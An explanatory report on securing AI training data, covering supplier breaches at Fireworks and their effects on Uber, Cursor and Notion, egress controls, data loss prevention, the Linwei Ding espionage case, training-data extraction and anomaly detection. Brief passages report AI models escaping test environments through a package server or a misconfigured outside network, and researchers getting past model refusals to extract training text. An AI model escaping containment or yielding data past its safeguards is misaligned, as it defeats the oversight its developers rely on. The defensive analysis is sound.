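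In its first bulletin, Fireworks wrote that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. David, who compared that bulletin with the update of 9 November, reports that investigators had since found access to secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited number of accounts. The first statement may have been accurate when Fireworks made it, but the investigation had only just begun. Customers who took it to mean that their datasets were safe received no further public warning about datasets for a month.

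The update also disclosed another breach, in which an intruder gained access to Fireworks' research machines on 24 October through an attack on a cloud provider that hosted them. The intruder ran an unauthorised program there and reached more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) puts the number of files in the tens of thousands, citing one unnamed person.

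| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder reads Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, and Uber cuts its data connections |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through its cloud provider |
| 29 October | A tampered extension appears on Cursor's marketplace |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about an incident |
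| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have reached customer data |
| 9 November | Fireworks reports publicly that an intruder reached datasets |

Fireworks linked the early October breach to a criminal group that steals access to models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking, so the thieves may not have been looking for datasets. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google investigators who saw such thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day on a victim's account. The keys that give access to models often give access to data too, so an AI company can lose a dataset to thieves who were looking for model access.

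**Uber.** The intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving-licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. The account was authorised to make these requests, so they didn't trigger Uber's alerts. Uber established on 13 October that the intruder had read personal information, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). When it issued its notice in November, it had found no misuse of the information. The notice didn't name the supplier, but Uber later confirmed that it was Fireworks, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). The same article reports that at least 7,870 people across three states were affected.

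**Cursor**, a coding company, had shared agent traces with Fireworks for model training by giving it a key to the storage bucket that held them. An attacker got the key from Fireworks and copied traces from the bucket. The key was read-only, but some traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into several online tools that Cursor's staff used, and found archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials there.

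One of those credentials let the attacker replace a file on Cursor's marketplace for extensions, which are add-ons to its code editor. On 29 October the marketplace began distributing a fake copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the fake copy tried to open a hidden connection that would let the attacker log in to the user's computer. On most computers this failed because the program lacked administrator rights, but it still sent the attacker details of the machine and its user. Cursor removed the fake after about 11 hours, by which time at most 5,000 users had received it.

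The theft of training data became an attack on Cursor's users, even though it affected only a small share of them. The stolen traces came from fewer than 0.05 percent of users, and Cursor says that fewer than 0.01 percent of customers had credentials exposed.

**Notion**, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort customers' AI conversations by topic or type for a feature called Insights. The thieves who hacked Fireworks got chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts couldn't be traced to a particular customer, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). Notion disconnected Fireworks, deleted its data there and switched off Insights.

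Fireworks says it doesn't store live requests by default and has no evidence that anyone stole them (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). If that is true, Notion's transcripts were probably stored input for the sorting jobs. A promise of "zero data retention" usually covers only certain services, so a customer who uploads a dataset to the same supplier has to ask separately how long the supplier will keep it.

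No one has publicly confirmed that one intrusion caused all three thefts. The October 24 breach can't have caused Uber's loss, which happened more than two weeks earlier. Cursor hasn't dated the theft of its key, and Fireworks told Notion about its loss only after both breaches, so either breach could have caused Cursor's and Notion's losses.

### Controls that would have broken the chains

A customer can send a labelling firm less data by having the firm's experts work on the customer's own platform. Mercor says many of its customers do this, and that it limited the harm to them. The supplier still recruits and pays the experts, but their finished tasks go straight to the customer. An intruder at the supplier would then find people's records and perhaps some instructions, but not the dataset. However, the customer has to build the platform, which takes work, and give outsiders accounts on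 it, which creates some risk.

Companies can also limit the data they send to model hosts. Fireworks' models are openly available, so a customer with enough engineers can run one on machines it controls and send no data to Fireworks. A customer that needs an outside host can still leave out whatever the job doesn't require. For example, a model sorting conversations by topic usually doesn't need the customer's name or the whole conversation. Cursor's chain would have ended at the bucket if Cursor had removed every credential from the traces before sharing them.

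**A company should give each supplier a separate key for each purpose.** Each key should open only the files needed for one job and allow only the necessary actions. Cursor's key was fairly narrow, so the attacker couldn't use it to change the traces or read other buckets. Separate keys also let a company cut off one supplier without interrupting the rest. At LiteLLM, this rule would have stopped the attack near its start, because the scanning step would not have had the publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff are now moving tests, scans and publishing into separate environments.

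**Companies can make keys work only from set addresses.** The storage system can check the numerical internet address a request comes from, as well as the key, and refuse requests from outside the supplier's network. A thief who copies the key to a computer elsewhere then can't use it. Cursor added such limits after the breach, where its suppliers' systems allowed them. These limits would have protected its bucket if the attacker had used the key from outside Fireworks.

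Allowing access only from approved addresses fails when the thief works from inside the supplier's network. On 24 October the intruder was running a program on Fireworks' machines, so its requests would have come from an approved address. Suppliers that rent cloud machines may also change addresses often, and a customer who approves the cloud provider's whole range lets in everyone else who rents a machine there. The approved range should therefore cover only the machines that do the customer's job.

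**Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them.** A supplier's system can prove its identity each time it starts a job and receive a key that expires an hour later. PyPI offers publishers a similar arrangement and recommends it over permanent keys, which a thief can save and use much later. LiteLLM's makers have begun to adopt it. Malicious code already running inside a job can still use the key at once, so short-lived keys work best when the steps that don't need them run outside that job.

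**Shared copies should have an expiry date.** Most of Cursor's stolen traces dated from 2025, although the attacker copied them in 2026. If Cursor had deleted each trace from the bucket 90 days after sharing it, even a theft as early as 6 October would have taken only traces shared since July. The older credentials would have been gone, and the attacker might not have reached Cursor's other tools. The owner should automatically delete the files in its own bucket. The contract has to require the supplier to delete the copies on its machines, including backups, and to report when it has done so.

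Expiry does little to protect data that the supplier is still using. A labelling firm may need the current month's tasks every day, and a thief who breaks in that month will find them. A company can reduce this risk by sending tasks in weekly batches and withholding each batch until the supplier has returned and deleted the previous one.

**Pinning a package**, which means naming the exact version that a system may install, reduces the risk of installing a tampered release. A lock file goes further and lists the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages bring with them. If somebody changes a file without changing its version number, the hash no longer matches and the installer refuses it. In the LiteLLM attack, customers who ran the official ready-made image, which pinned its packages, were unaffected, while many who installed the newest version from PyPI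 that morning were affected.

Pinning could have stopped the Mercor attack at two points. LiteLLM's build system would have kept using an older, clean Trivy, and Mercor would have kept using an older LiteLLM. But someone eventually has to update the pins, and might do so while a tampered version is available. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. PyPI took 2 hours and 32 minutes to isolate the tampered LiteLLM and 3 hours and 42 minutes to isolate telnyx, so a three-day wait would have avoided both.

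A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to install those immediately. And if everybody waits three days, fewer people will run new versions and notice that something is wrong. The LiteLLM attack was exposed because machines crashed, and fewer would have crashed if users had waited. But researchers also scan new packages without installing them in working systems, so their scans don't depend on users who install early. On balance, a company that holds valuable datasets should wait.

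**Contracts should require prompt notice and evidence.** Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October, the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber heard about it on 9 October. A contract that allowed three days for notice would have permitted this delay and would not have protected the drivers. A warning on the day of discovery might have let Uber cut the connection before the intruder read the data. The duty to warn should therefore begin when the supplier suspects that someone has misused a credential, because confirming a loss of data can take weeks.

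Early warnings will sometimes be false, and each may disrupt a customer's work for a day. Customers can accept that for their most sensitive data and give suppliers longer to report incidents involving the rest. They should also ask for the access logs, so they can check which files the intruder opened instead of relying on a phrase such as "no evidence of access". Until the logs show otherwise, customers should assume the intruder copied everything the credential could reach.

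An audit before the contract begins can find many of these weaknesses. David advises customers to find out what a supplier holds and what else its access can reach, and doesn't consider a general security certificate enough. Mercor's customers could usefully have requested the lock files of the systems that held their data, and Fireworks' customers could have asked which cloud providers hosted the development machines and whether those machines could read customer data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI planned stricter security requirements for suppliers after a breach at Mixpanel, which OpenAI says measured how people used its product for developers. These requirements only help if somebody checks them after the contract is signed, because a supplier can add a new package or cloud provider at any time.

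Companies should rehearse cutting off a supplier. Uber cut its connections on the day Fireworks warned it. Cursor had to deactivate the key, move its models to other hosts and replace credentials across its internal systems, and it temporarily disabled some features as a precaution. A company can prepare by listing every key each supplier holds, arranging a second host for essential models and naming someone who may order the cut-off at any hour. It can then switch off one supplier for ten minutes at a quiet time and see what stops working. A rehearsal could have shortened an intruder's access in a slower theft such as the one at Mercor, which lasted up to a week, if Mercor had warned its customers during it. It wouldn't have saved Uber's data, which was stolen before the warning came.

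A company has no contract with the unpaid volunteers who maintain packages it runs itself, and often has nobody to call if one of those packages leaks data. It has to rely instead on pinned versions, cooldown periods before installing new releases, and separate environments.

### When a rival buys into a supplier

A supplier can become unsafe without a break-in if one of its customers' competitors buys a large stake in it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale had been labelling data for several of Meta's competitors. Google reportedly planned to move its work to other suppliers, and OpenAI wound down its work with Scale.

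Scale said it would continue to protect customers' data, and a minority stake doesn't by itself give an investor the right to read it. But customers had reason to worry even if nobody at Meta opened a file. A labelling firm's managers know which skills each customer is paying to improve, how much it spends and where its models fail. Scale, for example, had confidential manuals on the weaknesses of Google's chatbot. Access rules can't stop managers who change employer from remembering what they learned.

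To reduce the danger to the files, a contract can require the supplier to give notice before a competitor acquires a stake in it, and to return and delete the data before the deal closes. It can also let the customer leave without a penalty. The supplier may resist early notice, because merger talks are confidential and a leak can ruin them. A workable compromise is to let the supplier stay silent until it signs the deal, then give the customer some weeks to withdraw its data before the investor gets any rights. Where what the supplier's staff learn is itself sensitive, the customer can divide projects so that no single manager at the supplier sees its whole plan.

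### One well-guarded supplier or several

A company could send all its data to one closely supervised supplier or spread it over several. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance per year of a breach in which thieves take everything it holds, breaches are independent, and close supervision of a single supplier would halve its risk.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Average share of the data stolen | Chance of losing everything |
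|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier holds everything | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One closely supervised supplier holds everything | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Four suppliers each hold a different quarter | 18.5% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| Four suppliers each hold a full copy | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |

Giving every supplier a full copy is clearly the worst choice. Dividing the data among four suppliers leaves the average loss at 5 percent, but replaces a small chance of losing everything with a larger chance of losing a quarter. This works well for expert data, since three quarters of a collection still has most of its exclusive value. If agent traces or private tests have to leave the company at all, one closely supervised supplier is better for traces, because a single credential can open other systems, and for any test whose owner can't tell which questions leaked.

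It is optimistic to assume that the four suppliers' risks are independent. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, and four labelling firms may all run the same package or rent from the same cloud provider. In the extreme case, one tampered package would expose all four quarters of the data at once. Dividing the data helps much less when suppliers share such dependencies, so a company that relies on this protection has to ask its suppliers which packages and cloud providers they use.

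A large supplier attracts thieves because one intrusion could yield the plans of several competitors. Mercor, for example, worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kannegieter argues that the US government should help protect such firms, as the National Security Agency already does for defence contractors. That would make it safer to rely on a few large suppliers, but it would also make customers more dependent on them.

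A company that relies on one supplier may hesitate to cut it off after a breach or a change of ownership, because the company's own work would stop. It is sensible to give each dataset to only one supplier, but keep a second under contract that could take over the job. The second supplier needs some regular work to stay ready, but that work can use less sensitive data, so the company doesn't have to create another copy of its most valuable files.

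## Controlling the ways out

A thief who has found a dataset still has to move it to a computer that the owner doesn't control. Egress controls limit which data may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. They can stop a theft at this point, whether the thief is a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen credential. A model trained on the data needs separate treatment, because its users may be able to extract passages of the data through ordinary conversation.

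### Closing the network by default

Most office networks let a computer connect to any site except those on a list of known dangers. A thief can get around this by renting a new server that is not yet on any list. On a network that denies by default, the firewall refuses every outgoing connection unless an administrator has approved the destination.

The list of approved destinations for a training cluster can be short because the machines need to reach only the company's own storage, an internal copy of the software packages they use, and perhaps a monitoring service. On a closed network, the tampered LiteLLM package would still have collected keys, but the firewall would have blocked it from sending them to the attackers' site.

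A rule that approves a cloud provider's entire storage service is too broad, because a thief can open an account with the same provider and copy the data into it. The rule has to name the company's own account as well as the provider. An approved server can also pass traffic on to somewhere else. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment this way, through the server that supplied their software packages.

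Staff sometimes need to send data out, for example to a labelling firm. A company can route every export through a single machine, called a gateway. The gateway checks that a second person has approved the export, inspects the contents, records a hash of each file and sends the files on. No other machine that holds the data has a route to the internet. Since most web traffic is encrypted, the gateway has to decrypt it for inspection and then encrypt it again. An intruder who takes over the gateway can therefore read everything that passes through.

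In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which cap the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because weights are so large, taking them quickly produces unusual traffic, which security systems can block. The company hoped eventually to set the cap so low that a thief would struggle to finish before somebody noticed. It also found that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, knowledge that would also help protect datasets.

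By August 2026, Anthropic's computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and programs had standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have important exceptions. The protections are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but Anthropic doesn't claim they would stop a sophisticated insider or a state with previously unknown hacking techniques.

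A completely isolated network would be stricter still. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. These measures mainly concern model weights. A closed cluster would also protect a dataset stored on it, but people have to read and correct expert data, usually on laptops connected to the internet.

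A company also needs to check that a closed network is actually closed. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, its models reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment because it was misconfigured. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on that one layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to check the configuration before every evaluation. A company can test the network that holds its datasets by regularly trying to send a harmless file from the protected machines to an unapproved address.

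### What a speed limit does for small files

Suppose a network allows 10 gigabytes a day to leave. Stealing a model's weights, at one terabyte, would take 100 days, but stealing a two-gigabyte set of expert tasks would take less than five hours.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text of 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 16 years |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 100 days |
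| Large set of expert tasks | 2 GB | 4.8 hours |
| 10,000 expert tasks at 20 KB each | 200 MB | 29 minutes |
| Private test of 500 questions at 20 KB each | 10 MB | 86 seconds |

The actual difference is larger, because text compresses well and model weights hardly compress. If the thief can compress the two gigabytes to a quarter of their size, sending them out takes little more than an hour.

The Mercor breach is a more realistic test. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the intruder could have taken no more than 70 gigabytes in a week, less than 2 percent of the four terabytes that the extortion gang claimed. Most of the interview videos and identity documents would not have been stolen, which would have mattered a great deal to the people in them. But the intruder could still have taken many expert tasks, because 70 gigabytes can hold 350 collections of 10,000 tasks each.

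The company would have to lower the limit to 20 megabytes a day to make stealing the two-gigabyte dataset take 100 days. A single slide presentation can be that large, so no company could impose this limit on a whole network. It could limit access to one dataset, though, by counting what each account reads from storage instead of what the network sends out. If each account may open 50 tasks a day, a thief with one stolen account needs 200 days to read 10,000 tasks, and a thief with ten accounts needs 20 days. The service account that feeds training runs has to read the whole dataset at once, so it must be exempt from the limit, and it should work only on machines with no route to the outside.

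A daily limit on how much data can leave only slows a theft unless it is paired with alarms on unusual access. The most a thief can take is that limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices.

### How software recognises protected data

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing files and messages for protected content. It can run on an export gateway, in the email system or on employees' laptops. It needs a way to tell protected documents from the thousands of harmless ones that leave every day.

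The simplest way to recognize a protected file as it leaves is exact matching. The company keeps a list of hashes of its protected files, and the software checks the hash of every outgoing file against it. This is fast and almost never raises a false alarm, but a thief can defeat it by adding a single space to the file. Exact matching works better for short strings that a thief has no reason to alter, such as customer numbers, and the software can search for these inside larger documents.

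To recognise a document that someone has edited, the software can break it into overlapping sequences of words and hash each one. Take this protected sentence:

*The nurse checks the dose before giving the second injection.*

A ten-word sentence that begins "the nurse checks the dose" and ends "the second injection" contains eight sequences of three words. If someone copies it but replaces "dose" with "amount", three of those sequences change and the other five still match, so the overlap is 5 out of 8, or 63 percent. Software that raises an alarm at 50 percent catches the copy.

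Now suppose someone rewrites the sentence:

*Before the second injection, the nurse must confirm the dose.*

The meaning is almost the same, but only "the second injection" still matches. The overlap is 1 in 8, or 13 percent, so the sentence gets through. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would catch it, but would also flag many unrelated documents about nurses and injections. Longer sequences cause fewer false alarms, but each changed word breaks more of them. The list of hashes also needs some protection, because a thief can hash likely phrases and see which are on it.

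A trained classifier is more likely than exact matching to catch reworded text. The company collects examples of protected and ordinary documents and trains a small model to tell them apart. The classifier then scores each outgoing file on its subject and style as well as its exact words. Expert data is hard to classify because a task for lawyers looks much like the other legal documents a company sends out.

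False alarms can also overwhelm the reviewers. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, according to trial testimony reported by The Wire China. If a classifier checked them all and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, it would raise about 6,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 60 people working full time. A company is better off running a classifier only on exports from its most valuable compartments, where there may be fifty files a day to check.

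| Method | Lightly edited copy | Reworded copy | Encrypted copy | Photograph of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Hashes of word sequences | Usually finds | Usually misses | Misses | Misses |
| Trained classifier | Usually finds | Sometimes finds | Misses | Misses |

None of these methods can read an encrypted file, but the gateway can refuse any file it can't open and make the sender explain what is in it. Screenshots are a lesser problem because the software can use text recognition to extract the words and check them. The software can't inspect a photograph taken with a private phone, because the photograph never passes through the company's network.

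In a case against several Silicon Valley engineers, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that they photographed screens instead of sending complete documents. But Google's security systems had detected one engineer's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. From May 2022 to spring 2023 he copied confidential documents from Google's network to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. They described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The documents weren't training data, but the case is still a good test of the controls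 in this section because, like a set of expert tasks, they were compact and valuable, and Ding's job allowed him to read them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes many controls at Google. A data loss prevention (DLP) system monitored and logged certain transfers, Google logged uploads to file-sharing services, and an alarm flagged accounts that seemed to be in two places at once. Only employees whose work required it could open certain sensitive information, and Ding had signed an agreement to keep Google's information confidential.

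The DLP system didn't stop Ding. According to The Wire China, Matt Linton, a member of the Google team that investigated Ding, testified that the way Ding copied the documents removed details the software relied on, such as the authors' identifiers and the folder a document came from. The software therefore checked information about the documents as well as their contents. A check based on word sequences would probably have recognised the text he copied, but it would have missed the 4,374 screenshots in the files unless it could read images.

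Ding's lawyers also attacked the labels and access rules, arguing that Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to keep the 105 documents at issue secret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the rating system. The jury disagreed with their argument, but software that relies on labels still can't protect unlabelled documents.

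A list of approved sites would not have helped either if it had approved Google's cloud service without distinguishing company accounts from personal ones. The speed limit in the example above would not have helped, even if each page took up half a megabyte, which is a high estimate for text. All 14,000 pages would then total seven gigabytes, which could have left in 17 hours under that limit, and Ding took almost a year.

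Google noticed when Ding uploaded 66 more files from China in early December 2023. Some contained information about employees, and the company suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any Google information in his possession. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

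Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads, which had been in its logs for up to 19 months. If the investigator had searched the same history on 8 December, Google would probably have found them then. Any alert about an upload should therefore lead to a search of that person's earlier uploads.

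The U.S. Department of Justice first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, alleging that he had uploaded more than 500 files. The February 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000 files and charged him with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so.

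At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors argued that the documents would let a competitor skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. The defence replied that Ding had never used, sold or passed them on, and its expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

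In August the judge threw out half of that verdict, the seven espionage convictions, for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven convictions for theft stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

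### What a trained model can give away

A company that sells access to a model lets outsiders query it, and the answers, some of which may contain training data, leave through an approved channel. Training makes the text in a dataset more probable as output. A model has memorised a passage when it assigns that exact passage a very high probability, and getting the model to produce the passage is called extraction.

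*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test for memorized training text. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 word for word. The dataset's owner can easily run this test, but a thief who has never seen the data usually can't, because they don't know how the passages begin.

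Early attackers worked without that knowledge. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues had a model generate a large amount of text and ranked the results by how likely they were to be memorised. They recovered hundreds of passages from the training data, some containing sensitive information. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) recounts later work by Carlini and colleagues, which found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt contains more of the surrounding text. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models. They also found a way around the training that normally kept ChatGPT from reproducing its data.

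More recent work has recovered much longer texts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers could reconstruct certain copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models. *Extracting books from production language models* describes similar attempts on commercial products, where the researchers had much less control. They recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its refusals, but only about 4 percent from GPT-4.1.

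The standard test understates the risk in two ways. It counts a continuation with one wrong comma as a failure, although the copy would be just as useful to a thief. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore measures near copies as well. Testers also often try each passage only once, whereas a thief can keep trying, and most models vary their answers. If a passage has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in each answer, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 answers is

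1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

Other tests overstate the risk. A model may complete a sentence correctly because the sentence is predictable, or because the prompt already contains the answer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately silly test in which the researchers asked models to repeat text given in the prompt. Capable models repeated their training data and comparable text from outside it at essentially the same rate. A fair test therefore has to include similar passages that the model never trained on, and only the difference between the two rates is evidence of memorisation.

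Famous novels are also a poor guide to private datasets. They are copied and quoted all over the web, so a model may have seen the same page hundreds of times. A private set of expert tasks has no such copies, which should make it harder to extract. But developers may train on a small, valuable dataset several times, and each pass counts as a repetition. The research above doesn't show how much of such a dataset a stranger could recover. The owner can find out by running the test on its own model before releasing it.

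New kinds of models may also need new tests. Diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, so an attacker who knows the end of a passage can ask for the beginning. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) includes attacks on fine-tuned models in which the attacker knows an answer and tries to recover the private question, which is often the sensitive part when a company trains on its users' conversations.

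### Making a model repeat less

Removing duplicates from the training data is the cheapest defence, and it often improves the model as well. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. In the same year, Lee and colleagues reported that models trained on text without duplicates repeated memorised passages about a tenth as often. Software can find near duplicates by hashing word sequences, as DLP does, so, like DLP, it misses reworded copies. Even without duplicates, a model can memorise text if it trains on the same data repeatedly, and it can memorise an unusual passage that appears only once.

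An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks the answer if it contains a long enough match with protected text. This is data loss prevention (DLP) applied to the model. It is useful for a private test set or a list of keys, where the owner knows exactly what must not appear. But Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a filter that blocks only exact repetition gives a false sense of privacy, because the model can produce the same passage with small changes. An attacker can also learn from a blocked answer that the passage is on the protected list. The filter gives no protection if someone steals the weights and runs the model without it.

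Differential privacy reduces memorisation during training and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training method M, which involves some randomness, is differentially private if for every pair of such datasets and every set S of possible results

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, adding one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Suppose a model trained without a customer's record would reveal that customer's secret by chance one time in a million. With ε = 1, adding the record can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3 percent, plus δ.

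The usual way to achieve this changes how training uses each example. Normally the program works out how every example in a small batch would alter the weights and applies the average. The private version caps how much each example can change the weights, then adds enough random noise to the total to hide whether any one record was present. Each step uses up some of the privacy guarantee, so the program keeps a running total of ε and stops training at the agreed limit.

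The noise makes the model less accurate. When Abadi and colleagues introduced this method for neural networks in 2016, they used ε = 8. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on a simple task, recognising handwritten digits, and by about 7 points on recognising objects in small photographs. VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that Google released in September 2025, was trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That loss of performance is too large for a developer competing to have the best model.

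The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If the same secret occurs in ten records, the exponent grows tenfold, and with ε = 1 the limit rises from 2.7 times the original probability to 22,000 times. One GitHub token in the collection of agent traces described earlier appears 1,023 times, so the guarantee would be worthless for that token unless the company removed the copies first. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what the records have in common. A competitor could still learn from the model's answers how experts approach a certain kind of task, which is what the developer bought the data to teach the model.

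Differential privacy suits a large collection of customer conversations better than expert data. With millions of conversations, the added noise can hide any one customer while leaving the general pattern clear. The same amount of noise hides much more of what the developer paid for in a set of 10,000 expert tasks.

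## Noticing a theft in progress

Limits on outgoing data only slow a thief down, and intruders often go unnoticed for weeks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, based on the security firm's investigations during 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. At the earlier example's limit of 50 tasks a day per account, a thief with one account could read 700 expert tasks in 14 days and 6,100 in 122.

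### Why a valid login raises no alarm

Some alarms go off when activity matches a list of known attacks that security staff have written, such as a hundred wrong passwords in a minute. A thief using a stolen credential matches nothing on the list, because the password is correct and the account has permission to read the files. This is why Uber's alerts did not go off, and a dishonest employee would not have set them off either.

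Some intruders try to make their activity look normal. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that more intrusions lasted between a week and six months in 2025 than in 2024. Mandiant attributes this to groups that use only the tools already on the victim's network, imitate administrators and delete their traces.

The other approach is anomaly detection, in which software learns how each account normally behaves and flags departures. Axelsson notes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this can reveal abuse of legitimate access rights, which is hard to describe in advance. Anomaly detection works only if the thief uses the account differently from its owner.

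### What to log and how to score it

The storage system should record the account, the file, the number of records, the time and the requesting machine for every read. For an export, it should also record the destination and who approved it. The company should log every use of a key, even if it looks harmless, because thieves often test a stolen key before doing anything else. It should also log the first time an account appears on a new machine or in a new country. Cloud logs can give early warning of a large attack. In Brosnan's *Sniffing out TruffleHog in AWS*, the security company Red Canary reports containing a threat connected with the Salesloft Drift compromise 28 days before that attack became public.

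Intruders delete their traces, so the logs should go immediately to a separate system where ordinary accounts can't alter them. The company also has to connect entries about the same person. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on Google's published systems, with 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Without a list of who owned which device, a person's laptop and account looked like two unrelated users in the simulation, and false alarms rose by 64 percent.

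The simplest score measures how far today's activity is from the account's average:

z = (today's count − average count) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies. Suppose a reviewer opens 40 tasks a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A day with 44 tasks scores 0.5, and a day with 400 scores 45. If the alarm goes off at a score of 4, the reviewer's account can open 71 tasks a day without triggering it. A thief could therefore read 30 extra tasks a day and finish a set of 10,000 in 11 months. Axelsson also warns that an attacker can gradually train such a system to accept the theft as normal, since each day's extra reading raises the average.

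The average has to fit the kind of work. In Canale's simulation, every system that kept false alarms to a manageable number missed the thefts of whole tables and other bulk copying. After Canale added separate averages for each account, table and hour of the day, the recommended system caught 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false alarms. Averages that didn't account for the hour set off alarms during nightly backups and missed most of the unusual copying between sites. Canale designed this fix after seeing which thefts had been missed, so it may catch a smaller share of new ones.

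Companies can also compare an account's activity with that of colleagues who do similar work. If a whole team reads three times as much before a deadline, this avoids flagging everyone on it, as a comparison with each person's own past would. People's work keeps changing, though, and *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that analysts who know the organisation have to keep adjusting the models.

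Several weak signs together can justify an alarm. Canale's system gives each sign a weight between 0 and 1 and combines them as

risk = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃).

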